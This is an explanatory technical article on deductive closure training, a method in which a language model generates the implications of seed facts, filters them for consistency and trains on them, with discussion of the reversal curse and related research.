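# Deductive closure training: teaching language models from implications they write themselves

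## Why learning a fact does not teach a model its consequences

Deductive closure training (DCT) is a method for teaching a language model facts and what follows from them. The model starts from one statement, called the seed, and writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts. It then judges which of these are true and trains on those. No person marks the generated text as right or wrong. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues introduced the method in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) and tested it on Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. The name comes from logic, where the deductive closure of a set of statements is the set plus everything that follows from it.

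A language model assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. Later they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents, often to add knowledge. A model that learns a fact this way often doesn't learn the fact's obvious consequences, a problem that deductive closure training (DCT) aims to fix.

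### What fine-tuning changes

Take a training sentence made of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise

$$\log p(w_1) + \log p(w_2 \mid w_1) + \dots + \log p(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}).$$

The training loss for a sentence depends only on the probability of each of its tokens given the tokens before it, so training does not directly raise the probability of another sentence that the first one implies. The implied sentence may still become more probable if the weights store the fact in a form that affects both sentences, but whether they do has to be tested.

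The simplest test is to ask for a fact in the opposite order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Because these people do not exist, the model's earlier training data could not have included them. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and the description in the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both orders.

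| Order in the training text | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

(The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.) Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse. A model trained on a fact in one order cannot answer questions that need the other order.

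A model with zero accuracy could still have learned partially, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They detected no difference at any of four model sizes. Nor did it help to change the training settings, switch to Llama-1 models, or add facts about other people in both orders.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry in knowledge it already had. When researchers asked it about 1,000 celebrities, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 had trained on, and OpenAI may have tuned it to avoid revealing information about individuals. But Llama-1 models without such tuning were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

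Reversing a statement requires inverting the relation as well as swapping the names. "Ann's mother is Eve" implies that Eve's child is Ann, not that Eve's mother is Ann. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the general form: if A stands in relation R to B, then B stands in the inverse relation R⁻¹ to A. A person or model writing reversals has to work out the inverse relation and can get it wrong.

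### The same fact in the prompt

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Answering from text in the prompt, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it each invented fact in one order and asked for it in the reverse order. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction.

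This comparison slightly favors the prompt, because the model sees the one relevant fact immediately before the question, whereas a fine-tuned model has to find it among everything else it has stored. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, removed that advantage by placing the entire training set in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model's score on reversals was still nearly perfect. After fine-tuning on the same data, it scored near zero on a multiple-choice test, worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had been prediction targets during training.

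Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, repeated the comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed on the invented celebrities, and allowing up to 16 attempts per question did not help. In-context learning still worked best. So the gap is not unique to GPT-3, though the GPT-3 percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models.

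However, fine-tuning alone produced some reversals at above-chance rates when Lampinen and colleagues used a larger set of facts about categories and their properties, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. They suggest that other facts let the model infer these reversals indirectly. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may arrive at "eagles are a type of bird" with the help of "eagles have wings". It is therefore useful to distinguish strict reversals, which are reversed questions that no chain of other trained facts can answer. The celebrity questions are strict reversals. A score that mixes strict reversals with easier ones will make a model look better at reversing than it is.

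The contrast shows that the model can already perform the inference, but fine-tuning on a fact does not cause it to do so. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but may answer correctly when the prompt includes the years of his birth and death. DCT uses this ability by having the model reason with the fact in its prompt, then training it on the conclusions.

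### How far the failure extends

Reversal is the clearest case, but models also fail to combine facts they have learned. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on biomedical and academic facts they had not known. One pair of facts was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. The models recalled between 97% and nearly 100% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of such two-step questions.

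Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer of the network to another, choosing the pair of layers that worked best. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Copying adds no information, so in many of the failed cases the fact was present in the network but not where the multi-step computation could use it. They argue that further training fails to fix this because the error signal shrinks almost to nothing once the model reproduces the training text, leaving almost no pressure to reorganise anything.

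Some failures that look like missing inferences may instead be failures to retrieve a fact when the prompt has an unfamiliar format. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of a small model the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had earlier seen other facts in five formats, and the other had seen them only as plain statements. When the prompt was the list item "- Capital of X:", the first copy gave the capital 97.7% of the time and the second 0.0%, although both completed the original wording almost perfectly. The second copy stayed at zero even after four times as much training on the capitals. The models had 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the effect may well be milder in large ones. But a model can get a reversed question wrong because of its wording as well as its logic, so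 training on varied restatements could raise a score without teaching any inference.

Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggested that the weights don't store a fact in a form that works in both directions because each update is myopic. Training on "A is B" may change how the model represents A so that B becomes easier to predict, but the update doesn't account for having to predict A from B later. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reached a compatible result by studying training objectives that do produce reversals. These objectives succeeded only when the training signal required the model to predict the first entity. Even then, the internal evidence suggested that the model stored two separate entries, one per direction, rather than a single fact it could read either way.

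Researchers disagree about how fundamental the cause is. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect the combination of next-token prediction and the transformer architecture, which nearly all current language models use. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data and got a one-billion-parameter model to answer 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none when it trained on forward facts alone. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse with their recipe. This is evidence against the claim that the architecture makes reversal impossible, and it is somewhat encouraging for methods such as DCT that change the training data, although the model still got half the questions wrong.

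### Coherent, complete and closed

Akyürek and colleagues describe the goal with three terms. Here, saying that a model "believes" a statement means only that the model assigns it high probability.

A model is coherent if the statements it believes are compatible with one another. A model that accepts both that Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan and that Meiji was the last Japanese emperor is not coherent. A model is complete if, whenever it believes P and P implies Q, it also believes Q. The reversal curse is a failure of completeness. A model that is both coherent and complete is closed under deduction. (Logicians usually ask only for completeness when they call a set closed. The addition matters, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement whatever, and a complete but incoherent model would have to believe everything.)

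A model can be accurate without being coherent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 350 families of reworded logic problems. The model was consistent 86% of the time on ordinary propositional logic but only 50% of the time on problems with stacked negations.

Coherence and completeness do not guarantee truth either. Consider a model with these beliefs:

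- Stephen Hawking was born in Russia.
- The country of Stephen Hawking's birth is Russia.
- The city where Stephen Hawking was born is in Russia.

The three are compatible, and each follows from the others, but all are false, since Hawking was born in Oxford. Adding more consequences would introduce a few truths, such as that Hawking was born somewhere, but nothing in the closure would reveal the mistake. As Akyürek and colleagues point out, closure is necessary for a truthful model, but it is not sufficient. They acknowledge that someone could use the same technique to train a model on consistent falsehoods.

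### Supervision without labels

In most fine-tuning for accuracy, people write the correct answers or label a model's answers as good or bad. A label-free method uses no human judgement of which generated statements are true. Akyürek and colleagues still give the model a few statements marked true or false as examples of the task, but nobody labels the text it then generates.

This saves labour, but the more serious reason to want it is that people may be unable to judge the answers at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested whether models could tell which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task at which they beat people. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The researchers had a model choose its own labels by searching for a set in which each label could be predicted from the rest and no two contradicted each other. This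 reached 80%, as good as training on the correct answers. They also trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with labels chosen this way, and on average it matched a version that relied on human labels.

The Hawking problem also applies here, because agreement among labels picks out a consistent scheme, which need not be the true one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of label-free methods on data with a prominent feature other than truth. Most of the methods sorted political statements by political leaning instead of factual correctness, and none was reliable across the tests. DCT has an advantage in some uses because it starts from a fixed seed, but how much this protects against the problem depends on where the seed comes from.

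### Where the seeds come from

If the seeds come from a trusted source, such as a reference work, DCT treats them as true and asks the model only for their consequences. Any error must then come from the inference, and a person could in principle check each implication against its seed.

A user may instead want to insert a new fact, such as Akyürek and colleagues' example that the British prime minister is now Rishi Sunak, no longer Boris Johnson. DCT again holds the seed fixed as true. The user wants the change to spread, so that the model also gives a different name for the prime minister's wife. This requires combining the new fact with older knowledge, which may be wrong or out of date. In experiments on inserting facts, researchers often use deliberately false statements to be sure that they were not in the model's training data. A high score then shows that the model followed the edit,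 but not whether it became more truthful.

The model can also write the seeds itself, in which case a seed is as open to doubt as anything the model derives from it. This is the only use of DCT that works without an outside source of truth, which makes it the most ambitious and the most exposed to the Hawking problem.

How much DCT achieves in any of these cases depends on whether the inference transfers and whether errors compound. A model that writes "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" and trains on that sentence should then be able to answer the reversed question, but so should any model trained on the same sentence from another source. It would be a larger result if the model also improved on facts for which it had written nothing. Errors could compound because the model also learns any false implication that passes its own check, and a later round of training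 may start from it.

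## How the model writes reversals and other implications

DCT trains a model only on consequences that the model has written down, so the writing step limits everything after it. The model receives a prompt made up of an instruction, between one and five worked examples, and the seed, and it continues the text. One prompt asks for implications and another for contradictions. Akyürek and colleagues write the result for a seed $s_i$ as

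$$R_i = I_i \cup C_i \cup \{s_i\},$$

where $I_i$ contains the statements that came from the implication prompt and $C_i$ those that came from the contradiction prompt. Both are random samples from the model that will later train on them:

$$I_i = \{r_{ij} \sim p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\cdot \mid \mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{imp}}, s_i)\}, \qquad C_i = \{r_{ij} \sim p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\cdot \mid \mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{con}}, s_i)\}.$$

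A statement counts as an implication if the model wrote it in response to a prompt asking for implications, even if it doesn't follow from the seed. The seed stays in the set so that, if the model also wrote the seed, a later step can reject it based on the other statements.

Akyürek and colleagues sampled implications fairly conservatively, using a temperature of 0.6 (lower temperatures make the output less random) and drawing only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They did not feed the implications back in to generate more, though they mention this as a possible extension. Since even a single statement has infinitely many logical consequences, the generated set is only a small sample of the full closure.

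### A prompt that shows no reversal

For fact-checking and for reversals, Akyürek and colleagues used a general-purpose prompt with one worked example. The example claim is that Cleopatra was the last active ruler of Egypt's Ptolemaic Kingdom, from 51 to 30 BC. Three implications follow it, roughly:

- Cleopatra was one of the kingdom's rulers.
- Egypt had a female ruler in the Ptolemaic period.
- The kingdom ended in 30 BC.

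The list contains no reversal, such as "The last active ruler of the Ptolemaic Kingdom was Cleopatra". Only the first item follows from the claim alone. The second also requires knowing that Cleopatra was a woman, and the third is a reasonable guess, since a kingdom could outlast its last active ruler.

The contradiction prompt uses the same claim to elicit statements that look very similar but conflict with it, such as that Cleopatra was the kingdom's first active ruler. This conflict also depends on the background knowledge that the kingdom had more than one ruler, since a sole ruler would be both first and last.

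Akyürek and colleagues expected that a prompt written specially for reversals could trivially reproduce all the test questions, so they tested a general prompt. With Llama-2-7B, the output depended heavily on the form of the seed.

| Form of the seed | Example | A reversal begins with | Seeds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence | the parent | 22% |
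| Description, then person | The ninth Chancellor of Germany was Olaf Scholz | the person | 43% |
| Person, then description | Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany | the description | 6% |

These percentages measure coverage, the share of trained facts for which the generated data contains the inference that is later tested. Even in the best case, the model wrote reversals for fewer than half of the facts.

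Akyürek and colleagues interpret these numbers as a strong bias towards text that starts with the person. The model fairly readily reverses statements that start with a description, which moves the person to the front, but it seldom reverses statements that start with the person. Parent-child statements name two people, but the reversed sentence has to start with the parent, who is usually less famous than the child. Berglund and colleagues suspect that sentences in that order are rarer in training text, which would give the model fewer examples of the kind of sentence it needs to write.

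Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found independent evidence for the bias in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned several chat models on facts about the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments, then gave them multiple-choice questions and told each model to write down the most relevant fact before answering. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began that fact with a name in 70.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of question. The 70.5% is the strongest evidence, because the model had trained on those facts with the description first and the question also gave the description. The answer options did contain names, which may have encouraged the model to start with one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the bias may reflect human word order, such as the habit of leaving longer phrases to the end of a sentence, but they did not test this.

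The prompt may add to the effect, since its one example claim also begins with a person. The rates come from a 2023 model, so a current model could well reverse more or fewer facts with the same prompt.

Most of what the model wrote about these facts was paraphrase or trivia, for example that Jennifer Lawrence has a mother. Sometimes it added information that wasn't in the seed. Given the seed that Sadie Frost's mother is Mary Davidson, it wrote that Mary Davidson is the mother of a British actress. This sentence has the word order of a reversal, but it would not teach the model to name Sadie Frost as Davidson's daughter, because it doesn't include Frost's name.

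### When a reversal is valid

The model can reverse some statements just by swapping their two halves. Berglund and colleagues note that if A is B then B is A, because identity is symmetric, and they intended each of their descriptions to fit only one person. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can be reversed in this way because "the director" indicates a single person, but "Daphne Barrington is a director" can't, since there are many directors.

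Other relations have to be inverted when the subject and object are swapped, so "mother of" becomes "child of". A bare swap, which leaves the relation unchanged, would turn "dogs are a type of mammal" into "mammals are a type of dog". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* warns that a test built on bare swaps may measure over-reversal, a model's tendency to reverse facts that don't support reversal. In DCT, a bare swap of these relations is worse than no reversal, because the model will train on the false statement unless a later step catches it.

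Even a correctly reversed question may have several right answers. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for reversals of edited facts and sorted relations by how many things can appear on each side. "Apple developed the iPhone" is one-to-many, since Apple developed many products but each product has one developer, so the reversed question, who developed the iPhone, has one answer. "*The Trial* is written by Kafka" is many-to-one, and a model asked what Kafka wrote could correctly reply *The Castle*. For relations like this, Xu and colleagues ask only a yes-or-no question, such as whether Kafka wrote *The Trial*.

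A mother can also have more than one child. Karen Lawrence has two sons as well as a daughter, so "Karen Lawrence's child is Jennifer Lawrence" is true but incomplete. Training on this sentence makes the model more likely to name Jennifer and less likely to name her brothers, and a test that accepts only "Jennifer" would show only the improvement.

A valid reversal of an inserted fact can also conflict with something the model already knows. One of Xu and colleagues' edits makes Paris the capital of England. If a country has only one capital, London is no longer England's capital, so the reversal has to replace an old fact. Crediting a writer with an extra book, however, doesn't change who wrote the writer's other books. A model that writes reversals mechanically would treat the two cases alike.

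### Implications that are only likely

Akyürek and colleagues also tested DCT on MQuAKE, a benchmark that inserts new facts into a model and then asks multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. They wrote two more prompts for this test, both using Hawking's supposed birth and upbringing in Russia as the worked example. The plain version lists five implications, including that Hawking's city of birth is in Russia, which follows from the premise, and that he speaks Russian and holds a Russian passport, which is only likely.

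In the second version, called correlative, the model first lists five facts related to the claim, then draws implications from the claim and the facts together. In the worked example, the related facts give Russia's language, head of state, continents, capital and currency. One implication is that the capital of Hawking's home country is Moscow. Listing the facts first puts them in the prompt, where the model can reason with them more reliably.

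Akyürek and colleagues then checked by hand what Llama-2-7B had written from the inserted facts.

| Share of the generated statements | Plain prompt | Correlative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow strictly from the seed | 30% | 36% |
| Are plausible given the seed | 78% | 69% |
| Add knowledge supplied by the model | 24% | 33% |

So roughly two thirds of the "implications" were not implications in the logical sense, and between a fifth and a third were not even plausible. The differences between the two prompts are less certain. The researchers checked about 350 statements across all their experiments, 100 of them from another dataset, which leaves at most 250 or so for these two prompts together. Gaps of six or nine points could easily be chance in samples of that size. (Elsewhere the paper puts the correlative prompt's advantage in new information at about 50%, but the figures in the table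 give 38%.)

The low rate of strict implications is perhaps unsurprising, since the model was imitating worked examples whose implications were often only plausible.

The model can write implications that do not follow from a seed. One seed associated Chauncey Billups, a retired American basketball player, with pesäpallo, a Finnish relative of baseball. The model combined this with the fact that pesäpallo is popular in Finland and wrote that Billups was born there. The two facts imply only that Billups is associated with a sport popular in Finland. He was born in Denver, and the seed contained nothing about his birthplace. If the false statement passes the later checks, which include an optional double-check of each inference, training on it will overwrite a true fact that the user never meant to change.

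Discarding every implication that doesn't follow logically would be too strict. Someone raised in Russia very probably speaks Russian, and a user who edited the model to say that Hawking grew up there would expect it to take that into account. But the model writes that Hawking speaks Russian, without a "probably", and is then trained on the sentence in that form. Akyürek and colleagues mention a version of DCT that would use probabilities instead of labels of true or false, but they leave it to others.

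### Narrower and wider prompts

Lampinen and colleagues used a closely related method, augmented fine-tuning, which trains a model on the original facts together with generated restatements and inferences. They wrote two main kinds of prompts.

Their local prompt deals with one sentence at a time. It tells the model to use only logic and language, regardless of whether the things in the sentence exist. This is the opposite of the correlative approach. It would rule out Billups's Finnish birthplace, but also the useful step from Russia to Moscow. The prompt has two worked examples:

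- From "trillips are taller than zax", the model should infer that zax are shorter than trillips.
- From "Engineering is simpler than science", it should infer that science is more complex than engineering.

The two examples list three inferences each. Three of the six are reversals that correctly invert the relation, and the other three restate the fact in its original order. Both examples are comparisons. One of the test sets also uses comparisons: a model learns that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and must then say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

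The global prompt contains the entire training set, followed by one document from it, and instructs the model to write everything that follows from that document given the rest. It has no worked examples. Like the correlative prompt, it lets the model combine facts, but the second fact comes from the training data instead of the model's memory, so the model has less opportunity to make things up. The method takes a lot of computation. The largest set of facts has about 2,200 documents, so it needs about 2,200 prompts, each long enough to hold the whole set. When Lampinen and colleagues compared the prompts on this set, every kind of augmentation did better than no augmentation, and the global prompt was generally best by a modest margin.

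The model that writes the augmentations can be different from the one being trained. In Chaudhry and colleagues' comparison, a more capable model wrote them. This makes the baseline stronger, but it no longer tests what a model can teach itself, as DCT is meant to.

### Continuations, which ask for no inference

An earlier method, from *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023), uses continuations instead of implications. The researchers gave a model a one-sentence definition of something new and sampled five continuations of up to 40 tokens each. They also gave GPT-3.5 a short instruction to extend the definition in a sentence that mentions the thing's name. Smaller models received only the definition, and the researchers added the name to the front of any continuation that lacked it.

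The smaller models made up a lot. Given the statement that NewJeans is a South Korean girl group formed by the company ADOR, Llama-2-7B wrote in one continuation that the group has four members and in another that it has five, with different names each time. GPT-2 listed ADOR as one of the members.

This does less damage than one might expect, because the method does not train the model to reproduce the continuation. It compares two copies of the model, a "teacher" that sees the definition $d$ before the continuation $c$ and a "student" that sees only the continuation. Training pushes the student's predictions towards the teacher's by minimising

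$$\frac{1}{n-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid d, c_{<j}) \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{student}}(\cdot \mid c_{<j})\big).$$

Here $n$ is the length of the continuation, $\ell$ is the position where the name ends, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Wherever the definition doesn't affect the prediction of the next token, the two copies give the same probabilities and the student learns nothing. An invented debut date therefore has little effect if the definition doesn't make that date more or less likely.

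An experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo supports this. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the correct text more probable, on sentences about the new entities. Their method reduced it from 31.0 to 25.3. When they used continuations written about other entities, with the right name added in front, perplexity still fell to 26.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from the definition, and little came from what the continuations said. In DCT, the content of the generated statements matters a great deal because the model trains on them as text.

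Continuations are poorly suited to reversals, however, because the sum covers only tokens after the name, so the model gets little practice at producing the name from a description. Akyürek and colleagues compared DCT with continuations on reversals and on MQuAKE. They used ordinary fine-tuning on the continuations, with the new fact in the prompt, because this worked better than distillation on MQuAKE in their experiments. That variant loses the protection against invented details.

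### What the prompt gives away

DCT needs no labels, but a person writes the prompt, and its examples show the model which consequences to look for. Chaudhry and colleagues object that prompts such as Lampinen and colleagues' are written on the assumption that the task's hidden structure consists of reversals and syllogisms (conclusions from two linked premises), so a different task would need a different prompt. In their own experiment with invented celebrities, Chaudhry and colleagues left out augmented fine-tuning because written-out reversals would have put the test questions into the training data.

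Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. Someone who simply wants a model that can answer questions in both orders already knows that reversals are needed. Two worked examples are very little supervision for thousands of facts, and they contain no information about which facts are true. Reversals can even be produced without the model's judgement. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, use a fixed rule to reverse each training text while keeping chosen parts, such as names, intact, and train on both directions. Every fact then gets a reversal, and no model can get the inverse relation wrong, because the backwards text is not a new claim in English.

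However, a result obtained with worked reversals is weak evidence that a model can find the consequences of a fact by itself. The 22%, 43% and 6% from the Cleopatra prompt are more informative, even though they are low. Results from the correlative prompt are somewhere in between as evidence. The prompt contains none of the test facts, but its example leads from a person to a country to the country's capital, and MQuAKE's multi-hop questions are chains of this sort. Some of DCT's success on MQuAKE probably comes from the researchers knowing what the test would ask.

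More recent work has tended to leave the examples out of the prompt. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), which introduced a method called SEAL, asks the model to read a passage and list implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content". Variants ask for a long or very long list, a rewrite, or questions and answers. Such an open prompt contains almost no information about the test, but it leaves the choice of what to write to the model, and Llama-2-7B's 6% shows that a model can fail to produce even a simple reversal.

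*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reuses SEAL's prompt unchanged. It takes one list of implications per passage, splits it into at most 30 statements and adds the original passage. However, the Qwen model that wrote the lists had already had two rounds of SEAL's reinforcement learning, which favours implications that improve later answers. The reward had therefore provided some of the guidance that used to come from worked examples.

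## How the method decides which statements to keep

Before training, DCT filters the statements the model generated. An optional double-check prompts the model to verify that each statement follows from the seed. The consistency evaluation then estimates how likely each statement is to be true and picks the most probable set of true and false labels that fits the logical links to the seed.

### The double-check

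The double-check prompts the model with the seed and one generated statement to judge whether the seed implies the statement or, if the statement came from the contradiction prompt, whether the two conflict. DCT keeps the statement only if the model assigns a high probability to "yes". Each prompt includes two worked examples, with a line of reasoning before the verdict. In one, an orange being a fruit does not imply that it is an apple, because not all fruits are apples. In another, a building can be both taller than 800 metres and shorter than 1,000, so the two claims don't conflict.

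These examples set a strict standard. A model that applied it literally would reject the claim that Billups was born in Finland, but also the reasonable guess that someone raised in Russia speaks Russian. It would also reject some sound conclusions from the correlative prompt, because the double-check includes only the two claims, without the related facts that connect them. For example, Hawking's birth in Russia does not by itself imply that the capital of his home country is Moscow.

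Akyürek and colleagues measured the effect by hand on 100 statements that Llama-2-7B had generated for CREAK, a benchmark of true and false claims about people, places and other entities.

| | Before the double-check | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 74 | 27 | 47 |
| Not valid | 26 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 67 |

The share of valid statements rose from 74% to 82%. (The paper's prose gives the first figure as 76%, which doesn't match its count.) The model's double-check removed 20 of the 26 bad statements, but also 47 of the 74 good ones. That left 33 statements, 27 of them valid. Keeping 33 at random would have left about 24 valid ones, and in a sample this small, the difference of roughly three could be chance.

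Losing about two thirds of the data is a lot for such a gain, though the loss varied. In the three CREAK experiments that compared DCT with and without the double-check, the double-check reduced the number of generated statements from 586 to 313, from 40 to 14, and from 28,711 to 14,342. The loss did no visible harm, since the trained model was at least as accurate with the double-check in all three.

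### The most probable consistent labels

To evaluate consistency, DCT first uses the model to estimate the probability that each statement is true. The prompt lists five labeled statements, such as "World War II began in 1965" (false) and "Dracula was written by Bram Stoker" (true), then gives the new statement for the model to label. DCT takes the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" as the next word and rescales them to add up to 1. The seed does not appear in this prompt, so the model scores each statement on its own.

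Let $t_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $r_{ij}$ gets the label true and 0 if it gets the label false, and let $T_i$ be a complete set of labels for the seed and everything generated from it. DCT multiplies the separate probabilities:

$$p(T_i \mid R_i) = \prod_j p_{\mathrm{LM}}(t_{ij} \mid r_{ij}).$$

Maximising this product alone would simply give every statement its likelier label, even if the labels contradicted each other. DCT therefore adds a constraint,

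$$c(T_i) = \prod_{j:\, r_{ij} \in I_i} 1[t_i \to t_{ij}] \prod_{j:\, r_{ij} \in C_i} 1[t_i \to \neg t_{ij}],$$

where $t_i$ is the seed's label and each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the seed is true, every implication must be true and every contradiction false. A single violation makes $c(T_i)$ zero. DCT then chooses

$$T_i^* = \arg\max_{T}\; c(T \mid R_i)\, p(T \mid R_i),$$

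the most probable assignment among the consistent ones.

With one seed, one implication and one contradiction there are eight possible assignments. The table gives the product for each in three examples with invented probabilities:

- Zendaya: the seed is "Zendaya was raised in the US" (0.6), the implication is that she grew up in North America (0.9), and the contradiction is that she was raised in Scotland (0.2).
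- Country music: the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" (0.6), the implication is that it began in Europe (0.3), and the contradiction is that it originated in the United States (0.8).
- Hawking: the seed is "Stephen Hawking was born in Russia" (0.7), the implication is that his city of birth is in Russia (0.8), and the contradiction is that he was born in England (0.3).

| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | $c(T)$ | Zendaya | Country music | Hawking |
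|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0 | 0.108 | 0.144 | 0.168 |
| True | True | False | 1 | **0.432** | 0.036 | **0.392** |
| True | False | True | 0 | 0.012 | 0.336 | 0.042 |
| True | False | False | 0 | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.098 |
| False | True | True | 1 | 0.072 | 0.096 | 0.072 |
| False | True | False | 1 | 0.288 | 0.024 | 0.168 |
| False | False | True | 1 | 0.008 | **0.224** | 0.018 |
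| False | False | False | 1 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.042 |

Only one consistent assignment has a true seed, so DCT keeps the seed if that row scores higher than the best of the last four. For Zendaya, the scores are 0.432 and 0.288, so DCT keeps the seed.

In the country music example, the model rates the seed as probably true, the implication as probably false, and the contradiction, that country music originated in the United States, as probably true. The assignment that matches all three ratings has the highest probability (0.336), but the constraint rules it out because the seed and the contradiction can't both be true. Accepting the seed and the implication and rejecting the contradiction has a probability of 0.036, while doing the reverse has a probability of 0.224. DCT therefore keeps only the contradiction, so the model's ratings of the other two statements correct its false belief in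 the seed.

In the Hawking example, the model believes the falsehood and has no related belief that conflicts with it, so DCT approves it by 0.392 to 0.168. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states that methods for making a model agree with itself succeed when the model's prior (the probabilities it starts with) closely approximates the process that generates the data.

### Generated statements can only count against the seed

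Two limits follow from these formulas. Akyürek and colleagues do not state either of them, and the derivations below are original.

The first concerns seeds whose truth is in question. If the seed is false, the constraint holds whatever the other labels are, so every generated statement simply gets its likelier label. Write $s$ for the seed's probability of being true, $a_j$ for those of the implications and $b_k$ for those of the contradictions. Dividing the best product with a true seed by the best product with a false one gives

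$$\frac{s}{1-s}\;\prod_j \min\!\left(1, \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\right)\;\prod_k \min\!\left(1, \frac{1-b_k}{b_k}\right).$$

DCT keeps the seed if this ratio is above 1. Every factor after the first is at most 1, so a generated statement can lower the ratio but never raise it. DCT therefore always rejects a seed if $s$ is below 0.5, however certain the model is of its implications. For Zendaya the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so DCT keeps the seed, as it would have if the model had generated no statements.

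DCT can't count a true consequence as evidence for a claim. This is partly reasonable, because a false consequence refutes a claim but a true one doesn't prove it. For example, "Hawking was born somewhere" follows from "Hawking was born in Russia" but is no evidence for it. However, a specific, surprising consequence that turns out to be true would normally make a claim more believable.

If the model's probabilities were coherent, a valid inference would never lead the evaluation to overturn a seed with a probability above 0.5. A real implication would be at least as probable as the seed, and a real contradiction would have a probability of at most $1-s$, so all the later factors would equal 1. DCT can therefore overturn such a seed only if the model's probabilities are incoherent, which the step is meant to detect, or if a generated statement isn't a real implication or contradiction of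 the seed.

Language models fairly often give contradictory answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* that Llama-2-70B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the DCT experiments, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

Newer models have related problems. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared specific completions with broader ones that follow from them, such as "dog" and "mammal" after "A Golden Retriever is a". The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, scored the broader completion higher in 64.7% of cases, but the 12-billion-parameter model did so in only 30.1%. This is weaker evidence about DCT, because a completion's probability also depends on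 how many other words would fit. Richardson and colleagues rescaled their scores to reduce this effect, and they warn against reading raw next-token probabilities as probabilities of truth. The effect is a smaller problem for DCT, which compares only the probabilities of "true" and "false".

Bad inferences are more worrying because they can make DCT reject a true seed. Suppose the seed is "Orange is a fruit", with a probability of 0.9, and the model has wrongly listed "Orange is an apple" as an implication. If the model sensibly gives that statement a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47, and DCT rejects the seed. The double-check therefore protects true seeds as well as screening the implications written from them.

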